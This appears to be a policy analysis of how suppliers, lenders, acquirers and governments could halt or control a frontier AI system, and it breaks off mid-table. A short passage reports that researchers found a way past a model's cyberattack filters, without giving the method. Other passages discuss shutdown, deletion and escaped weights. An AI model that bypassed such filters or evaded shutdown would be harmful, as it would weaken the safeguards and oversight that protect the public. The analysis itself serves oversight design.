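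Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and other terms restricted how OpenAI could sell it. In 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal to put ChatGPT on Apple devices, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it. That makes the deal weak evidence of independence, because a controlling company would also approve deals it didn't mind. Cases where the two companies want different things and the developer gets its way are stronger evidence. The CMA also found examples of these in OpenAI's search for compute, investors and commercial partners.

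OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but later in the inquiry gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage over "critical inputs". Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. A developer's account is poor evidence when its interest in overstating or understating the influence can change, so a body assessing control needs contracts and internal documents from the time.

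Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was $1 billion in 2019. The CMA's staff saw no reason to investigate it while they still could, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft briefed them on new agreements and a further $10 billion investment. They again did not investigate, because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The new agreements and investment left it at the same level of control, so they did not count as a new event.

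A body can write its definition to avoid both problems. The time limit for reviewing an acquisition should start only once the holder has the power and the AI system is important enough for the rule to cover it. A large new investment or supply contract should prompt a fresh assessment even if the holder's level of control stays the same.

The relationship kept changing after the decision. Vaithyanathan reports that in October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute and disclosed that it would hold about 27% of the reorganised company. Vaithyanathan sees this as dependence changing form rather than ending. That is partly right, but the end of the right of first refusal removed a real obstacle to OpenAI finding other suppliers. A body that tested only shareholdings would have missed the change in compute rights.

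### Google's weaker position at Anthropic

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google, which Alphabet owns, did not have even material influence over Anthropic. The two partnerships look similar from a distance, since in each a cloud company finances a developer, sells it compute and distributes its models. The terms were very different:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Google and Anthropic |
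|---|---|---|
| Investment | Largest investor, with over $13 billion | Non-voting minority stake, and loans convertible into non-voting shares |
| Board | No director, but an observer from December 2023 to July 2024 | No representation |
| Compute | Exclusive until January 2025, then a right of first refusal | Non-exclusive, with Amazon as the primary provider |
| Technology and sales | Exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology | Non-exclusive right to offer Claude to cloud customers |
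| Internal documents | Showed considerable influence on OpenAI's policy | Showed frequent contact, mostly on technical matters |

The CMA treated non-exclusive supply as evidence against a finding that Google had influence over Anthropic. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its suppliers so that it would not depend on any one of them, and none of the agreements required Google's consent to a course of action. But the CMA said that non-exclusivity is "not in itself a bar" to such a finding. A developer may be free to buy elsewhere even if no other supplier has enough machines.

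Google also had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, under a side letter that the CMA discovered only during another inquiry. The CMA gave this right little weight, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. This reasoning works for advice, because advisers who disagree can cancel out each other's influence. But it doesn't extend to compute, because any one provider may be able to halt a developer's AI system by withdrawing its compute, even if the other providers disagree.

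The decision was based on how Anthropic bought its compute in 2023, so it is of little use for judging the much larger commitments Anthropic had made to Google by 2026.

### Applying the same reasoning to providers

Both decisions concern whether a provider controls a developer. To find out who controls a provider, a body has to apply the same reasoning one step further up the supply chain. Providers depend on others for chips, buildings, power and loans, and any of these suppliers or lenders can gain power over them. For example, a chip maker might reserve its newest chips, which are scarce, for a data centre company on condition that it can approve the company's customers. The chip maker could then keep an AI system off those machines without owning any shares in the company. The evidence would be the same kind that the CMA used: how much of the input comes from one source, whose consent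 the provider needs, and who prevailed when the provider and its supplier disagreed.

The CMA's focus on commercial policy is less useful here, because the body cares mainly about one decision, whether the provider's machines keep running a particular AI system. A landlord, for example, may have no influence over a provider's strategy but still have the right to lock it out of the building.

A compute provider can also depend on the developer. A data centre startup whose only customer is Anthropic, for example, may do whatever Anthropic asks. This doesn't threaten continuity, since the developer has no reason to harm its own service. It matters much more for whether the system can be shut down, because the startup looks like an independent company that could cut off a dangerous system, but it might not dare to.

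### Lenders and guarantors

Data centre companies often borrow to buy chips and give the lender security, meaning a claim on the chips, the company's shares or its customer contracts. While the borrower keeps to the terms, the lender may have little control over the company. After a default, the lender can typically demand the whole loan back. If the borrower can't pay, the lender can seize and sell the chips, or vote the shares and replace the board. Some agreements also include step-in rights, which allow the lender to run the site or take the borrower's place in its contracts.

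A borrower can default without missing a payment. For example, a provider might owe $6 billion on chips worth $10 billion, and have promised to keep the loan at or below 75% of their value. It would break that promise if the chips' value fell below $8 billion, which could happen because a faster chip comes out.

The CMA accepts that a loan can give the lender influence or control if it comes with more rights than the lender needs to protect its money. Its example is a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower follows a particular policy. A lender's veto over which AI developers a compute provider may serve would also go beyond ordinary protection. A right to seize chips after a default would not, but using it can stop an AI system just as surely, so a body concerned with continuity should count both rights.

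A lender with a veto over customers or budgets has power from the day the loan agreement takes effect. If the lender instead has a right to seize or step in, it gains power when the borrower has defaulted and any period for fixing the default has ended, because it can then act without anyone's consent. Until then, the body should record the right but not attribute the provider's share to the lender. It will need the loan agreement, any public register of secured loans, and the provider's reports to its lender on measures such as the 75% ratio.

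Lenders with these powers are less of a threat to users than they may seem, because a data centre with a paying customer is usually worth more than its chips sold second-hand. A developer can reduce the risk further by getting the lender to agree in advance to honour the compute contract if it takes over the data centre.

Suppliers may take on a similar role. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it had guaranteed the rent on some partners' facilities in return for warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. Nvidia could owe up to $3.5 billion under these guarantees, and the partners have put $712 million in escrow to offset this. A guarantee like this only obliges Nvidia to pay. If it also entitled the guarantor to take over the lease, one default could give a chip supplier possession of a data centre.

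### Change-of-control clauses

Compute contracts can give a provider a say in who owns the developer. Mayer Brown reports that many treat any takeover of the customer, including a purchase of its shares, as a transfer that needs the provider's consent. A provider that may decide in its "sole discretion" can demand concessions in return for consent, but the customer can challenge a refusal if the contract says consent may not be unreasonably withheld.

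If a takeover happens without the provider's consent, the contract may allow the provider to end the agreement, raise the price, withdraw reserved machines or demand all the remaining minimum payments at once. A developer that owes $400 million a year for the next five years could then face an immediate bill for $2 billion.

Some contracts also restrict transfers to the provider's competitors, and one sale may trigger several of these restrictions at once. Suppose the developer is bought by a competitor of both North (35%) and South (20%), two of the four invented providers from the previous section. The sale would lead both to withdraw, and the system would halt despite its replacement capacity, just as it would if one holder controlled both. A body that looked only for common ownership would miss this, because North and South have different owners and have made no agreement with each other.

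The clause gives the provider a veto over one decision from the day it takes effect, which isn't control of the developer. The provider gains the power to withdraw the machines when a takeover goes through without its consent. To establish whether the provider has either power, the body has to read the whole contract, including amendments and side letters. Mayer Brown gives buyers the same advice and warns them not to rely on management's summaries.

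A provider's own loans, leases and chip contracts may also contain such clauses, so someone who buys a data centre company to gain power over an AI system could lose the chips on the day the purchase closes.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

A company can also take over much of what makes another company valuable by licensing its technology and hiring its staff. In December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. Groq designs chips for running trained models and is also a compute provider, renting out capacity through its GroqCloud service. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia. The licence was non-exclusive, Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive, and GroqCloud stayed open.

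Judging by the price, Nvidia seems to have bought more than a licence from Groq. *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year. *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* (The Indian Express) puts Groq's last valuation at $7 billion, less than half that total.

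Nvidia's accounts also suggest that it acquired a business. The company recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology and $14.4 billion, or about 85%, as goodwill. Under US accounting rules, goodwill is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of the assets it can list separately, and it includes the value of an experienced team. The accounts don't show whether Nvidia controls the company left behind.

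US officials have moved towards treating such deals as acquisitions. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, reports that a senior FTC official argued in March 2026 that they clearly involve buying assets within the meaning of antitrust law. In a letter published the same month by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), senators wrote that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". They argued that the non-exclusive licence would be worth much less to other companies once Groq had lost the people who kept its technology up to date.

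CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* dates the first news of a Justice Department inquiry to 9 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the department opened the inquiry shortly after the deal, to find out whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and sent the company a formal demand for information. The department had not yet decided whether Nvidia had done anything wrong. It might fine the company but would probably not undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed" to promote innovation and reward entrepreneurs.

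The department's inquiry is about whether the companies should have reported the deal, so finding a violation wouldn't show that Nvidia controls GroqCloud. Groq still sells cloud services, and in August 2026 it announced a $350 million funding round in which Nvidia planned to take part. Under the US foreign-investment test, control depends on who can decide to close GroqCloud's data centres or end its contracts, and nothing in the announced terms gives Nvidia that power.

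If the people who would have designed Groq's next chip now work for Nvidia, GroqCloud may have to buy from Nvidia or fall behind. A body should still attribute GroqCloud's present share of an AI system's compute to Groq, but record that its later capacity may depend on Nvidia. That dependence would begin when the key staff left, regardless of the licence's date. The useful evidence is how many designers moved, whether Groq can replace them, and whether it releases another competitive chip.

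An offer of jobs can influence a company even if nobody accepts it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft hired him two days later. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and Microsoft confirmed it would hire any who did. OpenAI soon announced Altman's return. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them, since Altman, other executives and the staff had also put pressure on the board. It accepted that the board might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's support.

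### Brazil's review of Microsoft and Inflection

In 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, a developer of AI models, and recruited almost all its employees. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, so the result was much like a takeover.

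Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reached a similar view in May 2026. The companies' turnover in Brazil was too low to require notification, but CADE used a discretionary power to order them to notify the deal within 30 days of the decision's publication. The commissioner in charge reasoned that an AI startup's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled people, so the arrangement had the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition. CADE then cleared the deal without restrictions, according to MLex's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. An authority can therefore treat a hiring deal as an acquisition without finding it harmful.

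On the day it ordered this notification, CADE closed its inquiry into a similar deal, in which Google licensed technology from Character.AI and hired its founders. TNOnline's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre aquisição de startup de IA* reports that the commissioner on that case saw reasons for concern but thought an order would come too late. She also thought it would be too burdensome, since Brazil has no lighter procedure like the short preliminary briefing that companies can send to the British authority. But both deals date from 2024, so the delay alone can't explain the different outcomes. A body that wants consistent results should say in advance what share of a company's key staff must move, and over what period, for a hiring deal to count as an acquisition.

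CADE took a different approach in the Amazon and Anthropic case, which it closed on 23 September 2026. Gazeta's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa* reports that the commissioner looked for signs of a joint enterprise and found no common decision-making body, shared budget or accounts, mixed team, jointly owned assets, joint pricing, common sales targets or shared responsibility to customers. He found growing interdependence and said the arrangement had gradually come closer to a joint enterprise, but there had been no change in who makes the decisions. CADE remains free to look again if the relationship changes.

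This checklist is useful because outsiders can verify most of its items from documents. But it measures how closely two companies work together, and a provider can be dangerous to a developer even if none of the items apply. Amazon could share no budget or staff with Anthropic and still be able to withdraw machines that Claude needs.

### Whether dependence should count as control

The main argument for counting dependence as control is that ownership tests miss much real power. For years, Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI without a seat on its board. Vaithyanathan argues that a test of accumulated dependence would let regulators act while a developer is still choosing its suppliers, before it is locked in. Tests of formal control also give companies a reason to choose an exclusive contract over a share purchase if they know that only the purchase leads to a review.

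Vaithyanathan also acknowledges that a standard broad enough to find dispersed influence would cover ordinary investment too. The National Law Review points out that licensing and hiring deals may help competition by giving startups capital, compute and customers while leaving them independent. If every large supplier or lender counted as a controller, small developers would find it harder to get compute or funding. The authorities also struggle to draw the line. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency could not write a "one-size-fits-all rule" on when hiring deals need notification, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). By June, the agency was asking the public whether its reporting requirements adequately captured these deals, MLex (2026) reports.

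Control means being able to decide what a company does, but dependence often shows only that someone else could harm it. A developer may depend on four providers at once, for example, and they can't all be deciding its policy.

Whether a broad test of dependence is accurate enough depends on the consequences of meeting it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies have important contracts with a system's providers, and five of them could force a provider to cut the system off. A broad test identifies all five, but also 19 of the other 95, so only about 21% of the 24 companies it identifies have the power. By the formula given earlier, that is high enough to act on if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false trigger, but not if the two are equally harmful. Dependence is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring a company to disclose its contracts, but a bad basis for forcing it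 to sell anything.

A body could narrow the test by requiring that the company can, without anyone else's agreement, stop the provider's machines from serving the AI system, and that the provider couldn't replace what it lost in time to keep them running. A pension fund with 5% of the shares would fail the first condition, as would a chip maker that has already sold its chips and can't disable them. A lender that may seize the chips after a default would meet both. So would a power company that supplies a site with no backup, although people wouldn't normally say it controls the data centre.

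The body should therefore give this power its own name, such as *power to withdraw*, and keep it separate from control. For continuity, it should add the affected provider's share to the holder's total when it checks the halting limit, and require long notice before any withdrawal. For stoppability, it should leave out rights that depend on a default or a takeover, because the holder may not have them when someone needs to shut the system down.

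## Defining termination

When a lender seizes a provider's chips, the AI system running on them may stop for everyone, slow down for a few minutes or carry on as before. A body has to decide which of these outcomes counts as termination, meaning the end of the system's operation. Everyday usage is little help, because "ended" can describe a temporary halt. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) appeared on 13 June, and the model was back on the market 18 days later.

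### What the definition has to settle

An operator usually runs many copies of a model, called instances. Instances often stop without users noticing, because other machines take over their requests. A model ends when none of its instances is running, and a model family such as Claude ends only when all its models do.

Even "one model" can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. A shutdown rule that named only Fable 5 would leave the same weights running as Mythos 5. A body that wants to stop a dangerous system should therefore identify it by its weights, though the service name can be enough if the aim is to protect that service's users.

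The body also has to specify which users the system must stop serving to count as terminated, and whether to count users or work. Suppose a system closes to its free users, who are 90% of its users but account for only 20% of its work. The loss would be almost total if the body counted users, even though the system would still be doing 80% of its work.

The body needs to set one limit for the depth of an interruption and another for its length. Users lose 18 days' worth of work in both a complete outage of 18 days and a 30% cut lasting 60 days, but most can carry on during the cut, so the total loss can't define termination by itself. If *q* is the work the system is doing now, as a fraction of what it did in a comparable earlier period, the limits could be *q* below 10% and a duration of 72 hours. The body should add up the hours over a longer window, perhaps 30 days, because otherwise a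 holder could switch the system off for 71 hours at a time and never reach the limit.

Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. In mid-June 2026 an Anthropic executive told reporters he was very confident that the two models would return within days, but they took about two more weeks. A body testing what a holder could do should ask how long the holder could keep the system off, and should treat an interruption with no promised end as long enough to count as termination.

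Speed matters because users can move their work elsewhere with six months' warning but not with an hour's. A continuity rule might therefore exclude endings announced well in advance, such as the planned retirement of an old model when its successor is ready. A stoppability rule instead needs a deadline for shutdown, because a dangerous system that takes 90 days to stop could do harm in the meantime.

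Whether a termination can be reversed affects both the damage it does and the power of the party that caused it. A party that can switch a system off and on again can repeatedly threaten to shut it down. Deleting the system does far more harm, but the party can no longer use that threat afterwards.

A continuity definition built from these parts might read: *the AI system counts as terminated when, for more than 72 hours in any 30 days, it does less than 10% of its defined job, unless users had 180 days' notice or an equivalent replacement.* A stoppability definition might read: *the AI system counts as terminated when no copy of its weights is running anywhere and nobody can start one without the authority's permission.* The figures are illustrative, but the two definitions will give different results in many real cases whichever figures are used. For example, a system that has lost 95%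 of its machines is gone for most users, but the remaining 5% may be enough to do serious harm.

### From restricting users to deleting every copy

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe a scale of measures a developer can take against a dangerous model. It runs from blocking particular users, through limiting how often or for what purposes people can use the model, to shutdown. They divide shutdown into removing the model from the market, powering off the machines, destroying the model and its associated data or hardware, and imposing a moratorium under which the model may return only after an independent review.

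The scale is meant for developers, so it doesn't include the case where a provider takes its machines away. The table below adds that case and applies the two definitions.

| Degree | What is left | Termination under the continuity definition | Termination under the stoppability definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| User restriction | Service for everyone else | Only if the remaining users account for less than 10% of the work | No |
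| Suspension for all users | Weights and machines | Yes, after 72 hours | Only if every copy stops and restarting needs permission |
| Loss of capacity | Weights, and any machines elsewhere | Only if too few machines remain for the job | Only if every copy stops and restarting needs permission |
| Retirement with weights kept | Weights | Not with enough notice or an equivalent replacement | Only if every copy stops and restarting needs permission |
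| Deletion of every copy | The knowledge of how to train it again | Yes, unless users had notice or a replacement | Yes, if no copy has escaped |

A restriction can be so broad that it is nearly a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, keep access when everyone else loses it. This would soften a shutdown without changing its classification for continuity, because the approved customers would probably account for much less than 10% of the work. The list may also be unsafe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company rejects the idea because attackers could break into the approved accounts and keep misusing the model.

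Deletion is the hardest form of termination to prove, because erasing one copy of the weights doesn't show that no other copy exists. O'Brien and colleagues limit their scheme to models whose developer controls access, since its restrictions are largely unenforceable once the public can download the weights. No party can terminate a publicly downloadable model in the stoppability sense, and a body should record that instead of naming the party that comes closest.

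### Shutdown in existing law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The developer must let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement concerns one organisation's use of one system. If a company stops a recruitment tool built on Claude, Claude keeps running for everyone else, and the company can restart the tool when it likes. A body defining termination should still include the "safe state" requirement, because an AI agent that stops halfway through a software update or a series of payments can cause damage.

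The Act also defines two broader steps, which the European Commission may request from developers of general-purpose models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while recall also disables it for those who already have it. This distinction comes from the law on physical goods and makes sense for a model that customers install on their own machines. The distinction nearly disappears when customers use the model over a network, because the developer must supply the service anew for every request.

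California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had much broader wording. It defined "full shutdown" as the "cessation of operation" of a covered model, its training and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Developers would have needed the ability to do this "promptly", and operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines of any customer using enough compute to train such a model. The bill thus covered termination through the developer and through the compute providers, but not copies held by anyone else. It didn't define "promptly" in hours or set a minimum duration for a shutdown, and a developer could have complied while keeping the weights.

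The bill also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but left them to decide whether continuity or the ability to shut down should take priority. California's later law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, does not require developers to be capable of a full shutdown.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, a 2026 proposal, sets a lower bar than termination, because a foreign controller would only need the ability to disrupt or degrade a service. That bar suits a test of providers, but a body that copied it would have to count every party able to slow the AI system down. In the US, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Participation was voluntary,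 and a review before release doesn't help once a model is in use. Ten days after the order, officials used export controls to get a released model off the market.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials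 that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written directive came at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

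On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

| Part of the definition | What the directive required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Those two models, while other Claude models kept running |
| For whom | Foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff | All customers |
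| For how long | Until the government approved | About 14 days for some users of Mythos 5, and more than 18 for Fable 5 |
| How quickly | Immediately | Less than five hours after the directive arrived |
| Whether it could be undone | Yes, with approval | Anthropic restored both, Fable 5 with a stricter filter |

Whether this was a termination depends on what the body named as the AI system. If it named Fable 5, the system did none of its job for more than 18 days without notice, which is a termination under the continuity definition above. Users could still use an older model, Opus 4.8, but it was weaker, so it wasn't an equivalent replacement. If the body named the whole Claude family, the system lost one very new model and probably stayed far above the 10% limit.

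Fable 5 had been out for only three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that two earlier models with similarly short lives, Microsoft's Tay (withdrawn after 16 hours) and Meta's Galactica (after three days), had few dependent users. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had already reached hundreds of millions of people. A body therefore shouldn't exempt new models on the assumption that nobody relies on them yet.

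### Who terminated the two models

In the shutdown, Amazon reported the problem, the government issued the directive, and Anthropic switched the models off. A definition that counted everyone who contributed would give Amazon a power to terminate that it didn't have, since officials were free to ignore its report. Counting only the party that switched the models off would leave out the government, which forced Anthropic to act.

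A better test is whether a party's decision would end the system in time, even if everyone else did only what the law and their contracts required. The US government passes this test because Anthropic only had to obey for the models to go offline. Anthropic also passes, since a developer can generally withdraw its own model. Amazon's report does not pass. It may not even have been necessary, because there were also calls from other companies, and the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post account cited by Herrera and Nolan. Amazon had a different kind of power as a compute provider and as a sales channel for Claude, but nobody reports that it used either.

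The full shutdown can reasonably be attributed to the government, whether or not officials intended it. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* rightly notes that the directive restricted only some users and did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and it applied to foreign nationals inside the US and among the staff of American customers, so blocking foreign addresses wouldn't have been enough. With the tools it had that evening, Anthropic could obey only by switching the models off.

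This also means the reach of a legal power can depend on the developer's software. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality within an hour, the same letter would have led to a user restriction. A body should assess what an order would do to the system as it works now, and reassess when the developer adds a way to separate users.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because the export rules weren't designed for models that people use over a network. This doubt makes little difference to continuity, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court might have taken much longer than 18 days to decide. The body should count a power if others will obey it for long enough to pass the duration limit, even if a judge might eventually strike it down.

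The episode is much less reassuring about stoppability than the quick shutdown suggests. Anthropic kept the weights and the machines, and by the company's account, the directive did not bar its American employees from using the models. Fable 5 also stayed online for more than seven hours after the 90-minute deadline because the company didn't act on the spoken demand. A shutdown power that depends on the developer's obedience is enough to threaten users, but it may fail if the developer refuses or has lost control of its system.

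Anthropic restored the service with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include earlier government access to new models and a significant amount of compute for government research. Some of this built on existing cooperation, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as a condition of restoring Fable 5. Still, a body that recorded only the length of the outage would miss any lasting change in what the developer does.

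### Four accounts of the SpaceX contract

No provider withdrew any machines in June. The contract between SpaceX and Anthropic is the opposite case, in which a provider may withdraw its machines while the model remains available to users on other providers' machines. The contract is also a useful test because the two companies and Elon Musk have described its length differently.

According to the prospectus that SpaceX filed on 20 May 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to make monthly payments through May 2029, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Eight days later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed itself for years. He called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side "thereafter", as reported in Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. The filing had not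 mentioned a six-month lease.

SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, added a detail that mostly reconciles the two. Cape Fear Advisors quotes it as allowing 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the shortest time the deal could last. Taken literally, though, his "thereafter" means 180 days and then another 90. Counting from the announcement on 6 May, either side could have left in early November 2026 under the first reading, or at the end of January 2027 under the second.

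The companies later changed the terms, and Anthropic described the new ones in its own prospectus in October.

| Date and account | Stated term | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, SpaceX's prospectus | Payments through May 2029, 90 days' notice | August 2026 |
| 28 May, Musk on X | 180-day lease, then 90 days' notice | November 2026 or January 2027 |
| 12 June, SpaceX's final prospectus | Three months, then 90 days' notice | November 2026 |
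| 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus | Fixed until January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice | April to June 2027, depending on the agreement |

Even the last row leaves some doubt. Cape Fear Advisors expects the two agreements to end no earlier than early April and the end of May. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) gives the end of April and the end of June. The dates differ because the prospectus gives only the months in which the fixed periods end, and Cape Fear Advisors counts from the start of those months while Infobae counts from the end. A body that relies on a notice period needs to know the exact day.

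According to a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated on X on 11 November, the contract would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November had kept the same terms, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice by 17 November. That is weak evidence about either side's plans, because the first fixed period doesn't end until January.

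### The right to reclaim the compute

Musk says SpaceX may take back the machines if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but the quoted parts of the two prospectuses don't mention such a right. Outsiders can't check this against the contract, since SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it did not have to file it. SpaceX argued that its business did not depend substantially on the agreements, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

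The claimed right to reclaim the machines would add little in normal times. From early 2027 SpaceX will be able to leave on 90 days' notice without needing a reason, so it won't have to show that Claude has harmed anyone. The right would matter only if it took effect in less than 90 days, or during the fixed periods, when SpaceX can't give ordinary notice. Its value to SpaceX therefore depends on how soon the machines would stop after Musk's decision, which he hasn't specified.

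SpaceX told the regulator that other customers would easily take the capacity because frontier compute was scarce, which makes a threat to withdraw more credible. But by the third quarter one customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and losing that even for a few months while new customers moved in would be expensive. Such incentives make a withdrawal less likely, and a body should consider them when it decides how urgently to act, but they don't remove the power to withdraw.

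### Notice periods

The notice in a contract is only the slowest way out. A provider may also be able to leave after a breach, suspend a customer for security reasons or obey a government order. The *effective notice* is the shortest of these times:

effective notice = min(ordinary notice, time to correct a breach, notice for suspension, time allowed by a legal order)

Suppose a contract requires 90 days' notice for ordinary termination, gives 30 days to correct a breach, and allows immediate suspension if the system causes harm. Its effective notice is 90 days if nothing goes wrong, 30 days if a breach goes uncorrected, and zero if the provider alone decides what counts as harm. If a court or an arbitrator has to confirm the harm first, the effective notice is however long that takes. For continuity, the body should use the shortest period that the holder can impose on its own.

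The same caution applies to contracts that look permanent. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable except after serious, uncorrected breaches. These terms mainly concern Anthropic's minimum payments. They are good evidence that the providers expect to keep the business, but Anthropic's duty to pay does not by itself oblige the providers to keep the machines running. In the prospectus that CNA describes, Anthropic warns investors that suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate its compute.

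The 90 days in the SpaceX contracts may be too short for Anthropic to replace all the machines. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX's capacity could end before its replacement arrives. At the full rate, SpaceX's machines would cost $37.2 billion a year. The firm expects Anthropic to spend about $45.8 billion under longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. SpaceX would then account for about 45% of the combined cost, but a smaller share of the machines.

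### Ending a contract and ending a system

Losing 30% or 45% of its compute would seriously harm Anthropic, but whether it would terminate Claude depends on the halting limit. The company could cut back on training or free access first. Its workload software also supports chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, so Anthropic would still have other kinds of hardware in use if it lost SpaceX's Nvidia machines. Users might notice slower replies and tighter limits for some months. Under the continuity definition above, that is a loss of capacity well short of termination.

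A body can avoid much confusion by using "end of supply" for contracts and "termination" only for the AI system. Lawyers use "terminate" for both, so a rule about "any party with a right to terminate" could otherwise cover every supplier with a notice clause, even one that provides 1% of the compute. The body should instead ask what would remain of the system the day after the supply ended.

The distinction matters even more to a body that wants to stop Claude in an emergency by using a right like the one Musk claims, because Anthropic could keep running Claude through its other providers. Such a clause could stop Claude only if every provider had one, all of them acted on the same decision, and each refused to replace the capacity the others withdrew.

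## Finding the single points of termination

Claude would probably keep running if it lost SpaceX's machines because other companies also supply its compute. Having several suppliers protects a system against any one of them, but not against a party or service they all depend on. A body can find these shared dependencies with a method that reliability engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants.

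### From the job to the cut sets

The method has four steps:

1. State the job the system must keep doing, and how long it may stop.
2. Draw everything the job depends on, and everything those things depend on in turn.
3. List the minimal cut sets.
4. Mark every minimal cut set that has only one member.

A cut set is a set of components or parties whose joint failure or withdrawal stops the system. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would. Engineers usually draw the dependencies as a tree with the system's failure at the top. Under each event they list its possible causes and note whether any one is enough or several must occur together. The tree could be extended indefinitely, so the body should stop wherever a loss would take too long to reach the system. For example, it can leave out a power plant's fuel supplier if the plant keeps a month's fuel on site.

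In a hypothetical AI system, three providers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, supply 40%, 35% and 25% of the compute. One developer runs the system, which answers users' requests and must not stop for more than 72 hours. With less than half its present compute, the system becomes so overloaded that hardly anyone gets an answer, and the developer can't find other machines in time. An outside company runs the account-management service, which checks every login. Two storage companies each keep a copy of the weights, which the machines load whenever they restart.

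| Minimal cut set | Members | Why the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | It can withdraw the model everywhere |
| Account-management service | 1 | Nobody can log in |
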